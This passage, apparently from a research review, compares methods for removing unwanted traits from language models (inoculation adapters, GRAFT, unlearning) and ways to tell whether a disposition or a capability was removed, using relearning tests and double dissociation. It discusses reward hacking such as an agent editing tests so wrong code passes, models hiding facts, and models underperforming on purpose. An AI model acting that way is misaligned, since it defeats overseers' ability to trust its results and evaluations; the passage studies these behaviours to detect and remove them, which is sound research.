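*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter that the developer can delete. The researchers first train this adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that show both wanted and unwanted traits. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The unwanted trait is in the removable adapter because the researchers put it there in advance, so training pushes the second adapter less toward learning it.

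Inoculation adapters work for traits that no instruction can bring out, including skills the model lacks. In one experiment, the training answers were in French written in a cipher. The cipher moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8 places, and so on, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". The model could already write French but couldn't use the cipher even when asked. After training with an inoculation adapter, it answered in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no ordinary French. Inoculation prompting failed to keep the cipher out.

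In this report's terms, answering in French is a disposition and using the cipher is a capability. The method let the disposition through and kept out the capability. In most of the other experiments, it kept out dispositions, such as flattery. The same training procedure can therefore keep out either one, depending on the data used to train the first adapter.

Controls suggest that the content of that adapter matters. A random adapter of the same size had about as little effect as no adapter. One trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but it reduced the wanted one too. Riché and colleagues also looked for prompts that would bring the unwanted trait back, like those that defeat inoculation prompting. With the basic version of their method, they found no prompt that brought out the trait more than it did in the original model. An automated search also found none,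 which they call weak evidence that no such prompts exist.

The basic version also suppresses some of what the developer wants to keep. Two variants learn when to turn the first adapter down, so they keep more of the wanted trait but suppress the unwanted one less. The variant that keeps the most of the wanted trait also has the most visible hidden triggers. Averaged over nine experiments, the three versions gave the best trade-offs of all the methods tested, though the uncertainty is too large to say by how much.

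The results also bear on why inoculation works. The original idea was that a model told to cheat is only following instructions when it cheats, so it doesn't learn to disobey. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project later gave a different explanation, that the instruction makes the model behave *worse* than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. An inoculation adapter works without any instruction to obey, which favours the second explanation.

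The methods differ mainly in what the developer needs to have beforehand:

| Method | What the developer removes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction | Words that bring out the behaviour |
| Preventative steering | A vector added to the activations | Contrasting examples that the model can produce |
| Inoculation adapter | A frozen adapter | Training data that show the behaviour by itself |
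| GRAFT | An adapter that learns during the main run | A monitor that catches some cases |

GRAFT's requirement suits reinforcement learning best, because the developer may not know what the hacks will look like until the model finds them. An adapter that learns during the run can also keep up as the behaviour changes. In a fine-tuning experiment with a larger model, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter, so Ward and colleagues doubt that inoculation by a fixed adapter fully explains GRAFT's effect.

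### Routing without labels

Even a poor monitor has to detect some hacks. In 2026, a researcher with a single graphics card tried to do without a monitor by computing a direction for cheating from about 20 pairs of honest and cheating programs. The researcher planned to route each answer according to how far it lay in that direction.

At first this seemed to work perfectly, reducing cheating to zero, but a direction separating vampires from werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the researcher had given the model cheating programs from another source and honest programs it had written itself. Almost any meaningful direction could separate the two sources, whether or not it was related to cheating. When the model had written all the programs, no direction worked well enough. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best direction made without labels scored 0.45 at identifying cheating programs,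 and even a direction fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69.

The researcher then dropped the routing and used the examples only to set the starting weights of two adapters, one leaning towards cheating and one away from it. Training updated both adapters on all the data. With both active, the model cheated in 53% of its answers, and deleting the first adapter reduced this to about 20%. But when the researcher reversed the two starting points, the model left after the deletion still cheated only 22% of the time, and it solved nearly as many problems. On a test of 32 prompts, that difference is too small to show that the starting direction mattered much. Deleting one of two adapters that were trained together will remove some of nearly anything the model learned, so a label-free method has to outperform that baseline before we can say it has found the disposition.

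## How can one tell which of the two was removed?

If a model stops cheating after a developer deletes one of its adapters, it may have lost the tendency to cheat, the ability, or part of each. How often it cheats in ordinary use can't settle this, because either loss would lower the rate. The developer can also ask the model to cheat, see how much training brings the cheating back, and test the model on other tasks that need the same skill. The two explanations predict different results:

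| Measurement | If only the disposition went | If the capability went |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model does it by default | Falls | Falls |
| How often it does it when asked | Stays high, unless the model also became less willing to comply | Falls |
| Training needed to bring it back | Much less than a never-taught model needs | About as much as a never-taught model needs |
| Other tasks that need the same skill | Unchanged | Worse |

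A never-taught model has had the same training, minus the data that teach the behaviour. The other tasks have to depend on the part of the skill that the developer meant to delete. Storytelling would be a poor choice for testing whether a model has lost its Spanish, because the model can still tell a story in English.

Asking a model to cheat is a better test when the prompts increase in strength, like those in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. If the model cheats less than before at every strength but still cheats more under stronger prompts, its disposition has shifted. If its cheating rate stays near zero even under the strongest prompts, it may have lost the skill, or it may just not be complying.

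In this invented case, a coding agent sometimes cheats by editing the tests for its program so that a wrong program passes. Three developers each try a different method of removing the cheating from their own copy of the agent. Each then fine-tunes the copy on examples of cheating until it cheats as often as it did before the removal. A model that was never taught to cheat needs 2,000 examples to reach that rate. The related task is to review other people's tests for flaws that would let a wrong program pass.

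| Invented numbers | Before | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats by default | 40% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Cheats when asked | 90% | 88% | 3% | 3% |
| Examples needed to return to 40% | – | 30 | 1,900 | 40 |
| Finds flaws in other people's tests | 80% | 79% | 35% | 78% |

Removal A changed only what the agent does by default. Removal B seems to have destroyed the agent's skill at cheating and made it somewhat worse at reviewing. Removal C looks the same as B until the developer retrains the agent or asks it to review tests. After removal C, the agent retains the skill but has lost a broader disposition that includes cheating on request. An ordinary reward might therefore soon bring the cheating back after removal C, but probably not after removal B.

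### Bringing it back

Relearning is the hardest of these measurements to interpret. Fine-tuning a model on the facts it is supposed to have lost teaches it those facts again, so their return is little evidence that the model had kept them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

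They count a fact as fully removed if the weights afterwards don't depend on what the right answer was. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had completely lost this fact would have the same weights, apart from chance differences in training. With θ for the weights before the removal, U for the removal method and Y for the right answer, the condition is

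I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

To estimate this, Deeb and Roger applied three removal methods to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They then retrained it on 628 of the removed facts and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that share little information, such as the years of events in the twentieth century, so that learning some shouldn't help with the rest. Their measure was

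recovery rate = (treated model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, retraining a model on some of the facts targeted for unlearning brought its accuracy on the others back to at least 88% of its original level, with every unlearning method tested. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods had mostly hidden the facts, and that retraining reversed a general propensity to hide them. If they are right, the methods mostly removed a disposition rather than a capability.

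A control supports this conclusion. A model that had never learned a set of random birthdays got at most 31% of them right after retraining on other birthdays, where guessing would give 25%. But when Deeb and Roger first taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, little more than guessing would produce. Facts just taught to a model may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and tests that use them may overstate how well a method works.

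The test could miss facts that are each hidden in a different place in the model. It also doesn't work for skills such as coding, because practice on some problems helps with the rest. For a skill, the tester needs to compare the model with one that was never taught it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) made this comparison with models trained on SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters. Models that had never learned to write closed rings of atoms needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to acquire the ability as models from which it had been removed.

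Training a never-taught model at full size is expensive, so testers often have to use filtered models or small ones instead. The result can also depend on when the tester stops retraining. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, the routed model and the strictly filtered one recovered fully at the same point, but the routed model lagged behind for the first 150 of about 350 steps. The same gain in accuracy also means different things from different starting points, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models with nearly equal accuracy before retraining.

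### Models with known contents

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested whether such measurements can detect hidden knowledge. Kaleem taught two small language models the birthplaces of invented people, then made versions of them in which the lower layers were frozen and only the upper layers were trained to stop giving the answers. Because the lower layers were frozen, they still encode whatever they did before, so these versions hide the facts without losing them.

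The models' answers hardly distinguished these versions from models that had never learned the facts (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). Linear probes did much better (0.81 to 0.91), as did retraining on the facts about half the people and testing on the other half (0.65 to 0.80).

Kaleem then measured standard removal methods in the same way, and the two internal tests gave conflicting results. After RMU, the method that scrambles activations, a probe on the last layer of one model scored 0.50, as if the facts were gone, but relearning scored 0.82. Kaleem reports the same conflict for NPO, which trains a model away from the right answers. That case is less convincing because the two tests gave similar scores in the same model, 0.57 to 0.62 for the last-layer probe and 0.58 to 0.61 for relearning.

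Hidden facts also left a sign in the outputs. Every treated model gave the correct birthplace a much lower probability than a model that was never taught the fact. After RMU the difference was 8 nats, which makes the correct city about 3,000 times less likely. Part of the drop was general damage, since the correct cities for people that none of the models had learned about also became less likely, but the removed facts fell further in every treated model. A model that was never taught about a person has no reason to rank their true birthplace below other cities, so the extra drop suggests that the treated models learned to avoid the removed facts.

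*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that models trained to match the outputs of a model that was never taught certain capabilities still keep those capabilities in latent form. Distilling one of these trained models into another network preserved the wanted behaviour and discarded the latent capabilities.

### When slow relearning misleads

If a model relearns a skill faster than a model that was never taught it, that is good evidence that the skill was still there. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the skill was gone, because the removal method may only have made the model harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had treated to resist fine-tuning. After trying many step sizes and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

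Some treated models even take longer to relearn something than untaught models take to learn it. In *DETER* (2026), researchers actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining, and the models resisted medical fine-tuning more than models whose pretraining data was only filtered. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found something similar for the lowest-level rules of an artificial grammar. A new network learns these rules almost at once, but a fine-tuned network took longer because retraining first had to undo the suppression. The fine-tuned network regained most higher-level rules much faster than a new network learned them, but it lost this advantage if the original fine-tuning had gone on long enough. A change of disposition can therefore become a loss of capability with further training.

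Relearning speed also depends on how strong a disposition is. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that points to a wrong answer. They trained the cheating out in several ways, then tried to bring it back with either the original cheating examples or 6,000 unrelated examples of reasoning. The unrelated examples contain no cheating, so any cheating that returns after training on them must come from something the model kept.

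Fine-tuning on honest answers often left the cheating easy to reactivate. A method called PEARL, which starts the model partway through a dishonest answer and rewards it for recovering, usually gave more lasting results. Since any competent model can copy a letter from a hint, PEARL must have made the disposition to cheat harder to restore rather than removed the skill.

### Told to hack

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, routes unwanted behaviour into a removable "forget" adapter. Their largest experiment with it is a real case that resembles removal C. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing coding tasks from a collection called Terminal Wrench. Half the records contained reward hacking, and a fifth of those had labels. They then deleted the forget adapter and tested the model on 99 new tasks whose grading had exploitable flaws.

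In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to act as a tester, look for ways to pass without doing the work, and *not* solve the task in the intended way. If it found no exploit, it was to stop and say so.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Tasks hacked when told to hack |
|---|---|
| Untrained | About 30% |
| Trained only on honest records | About 30% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 80% |
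| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 0% |

The GRAFT model solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained only on honest records. Ward and colleagues read its transcripts and found that it never attempted a hack and always tried to solve the task honestly, even though the prompt had forbidden honest solutions. They remark that ignoring such an instruction may not be desirable, and offer the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce propensities.

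A standard capability test would lead to a different conclusion, that the model can't hack these tasks, because the test records only the best score, which here is 0 out of 99. Harding and Sharadin's definition supports neither conclusion, because the model never tried.

Ward and colleagues' reading is probably right. Their model still codes well, and it contains the original weights, frozen, which can hack about 30% of the tasks. Deleting the retain adapter too would restore the untrained model. Ward's model also hacked less than one trained on no hacks, much as Kaleem's treated models gave the right answer less probability than a model that was never taught it. But none of this shows whether the retain adapter only stops the model from attempting a hack or also interferes with finding the flaw.

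A relearning test would help to decide between these, but neither the paper nor its appendices report one. One could fine-tune the GRAFT model on a few hacks of one kind, such as editing a test file, and see whether it starts to find other kinds in new tasks. One would also fine-tune the untrained model on the same examples for comparison. If the GRAFT model caught up after a handful of examples, it had kept the skill. If it began to attempt hacks but kept failing where the untrained model succeeded, the removal had damaged the skill as well. An easier test would be to ask the GRAFT model to find and repair flaws in the grading, which needs much the same skill but involves no cheating.

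The result also comes from one training run per method, with one attempt per task. Even if that run is typical, a model that hacks 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of hacking none of the 99 tasks. Without the instruction to hack, models trained with most of the methods hacked fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the methods hardly differed in default behaviour.

### Other reasons for a zero

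The GRAFT model might have become worse at following unusual instructions in general. Training on honest records can't fully explain why it doesn't hack when told to, since the model trained only on those records still did. But a tester should also give the GRAFT model a harmless instruction that forbids the normal solution, such as listing the files it would change without changing them. If it solves the task anyway, its refusal to hack is only weak evidence of a change specific to hacking.

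Broader damage can also look like a successful removal. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, after gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted answers, hints made Qwen3-4B cheat only 0.6% of the time, down from 72%. But the model also gave the right answer only 0.7% of the time when the question came with a hint, compared with 40% without one.

Any of these measurements can rely on too narrow a range of tests. A model may stop giving an answer in one format but still give it in another, so Deeb and Roger removed facts using plain text and tested for them with multiple-choice questions. Testers should also look for the best prompt for the original and the treated model separately, and allow several attempts. If a measurement depends on the model's cooperation, a model that underperforms on purpose can appear to have lost a capability.

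### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer the parts of the mind from the effects of brain damage. Suppose damage to the temporal lobes leaves a patient worse at telling objects apart by sight but not by touch. Those lobes may serve vision in particular, or telling objects apart by sight may just be easier to disrupt. According to Davies's *Double Dissociation*, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 to look for another patient, with damage elsewhere, who has the opposite pattern. Such a patient would count against the idea that sight is just more fragile. Teuber called the pair a double dissociation. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the principle to the physician Bouillaud in 1825. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) describes a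 standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

The equivalent for a model that cheats would be a pair of interventions like this:

| Invented numbers | Tries to cheat | Succeeds when it tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 80% |
| After removing the tendency | 2% | 80% |
| After removing the skill | 50% | 10% |

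Most removal experiments aim for only one of the two patterns. If a model tries less but is just as skilled when it does try, the tendency may only be more fragile than the skill, so that any damage would affect it first. The harmfulness and refusal directions also show only a one-way dissociation, because steering along the harmfulness direction changed refusals as well as judgements of harm.

Davies argues that a double dissociation supports separate parts only as the best available explanation, not as the "conclusive proof" Teuber wrote of. The inference assumes that damage can remove parts of the mind but not add new ones. Ablation satisfies this assumption, but further training doesn't, because it can add processing that suppresses a behaviour. The inference also assumes that the patients' minds had the same structure before the damage. Developers can satisfy the equivalent assumption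 for networks by trying both interventions on identical copies.

The same pattern can have several other causes. Bates and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in how much of one general resource, such as attention, they have left. One has 75% and the other 30%. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the resource. On the other, it holds steady until about 30% of the resource is gone, then drops steeply. The mildly impaired patient does better on the second task and the badly impaired patient does better on the first, though neither has lost a separate part. Two removals that damage a model to different degrees could produce the same pattern. A developer can check for this by applying each removal at several strengths and plotting trying against succeeding. If one resource explains the results, all the points should lie along a single curve.

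An apparent double dissociation may also be due to chance. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, present a network with a single mechanism that still shows apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who switched off hundreds of random groups of attention heads and reported the two most lopsided results might well find an apparent double dissociation too. It would help to report how often random deletions of the same size give results as lopsided as the ones reported.

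Backup strategies can also mislead. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. People normally use their legs and their right hand for both. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write properly, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The injuries affect the tasks differently because picking fruit has a substitute for the right hand and writing has a substitute for the legs, even though neither task has a body part of its own. Similarly, a model may keep a skill after an ablation only because there is a second copy elsewhere in the network.

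Chater's other example is allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another has the reverse problem. This doesn't mean that people digest the two foods in separate systems, because almost all of the process is the same. This is a strong objection for anyone trying to map the mind, but a weaker one for a developer. To remove a tendency and keep a skill, the developer needs only some part that the tendency depends on and the skill doesn't, even if they share everything else.
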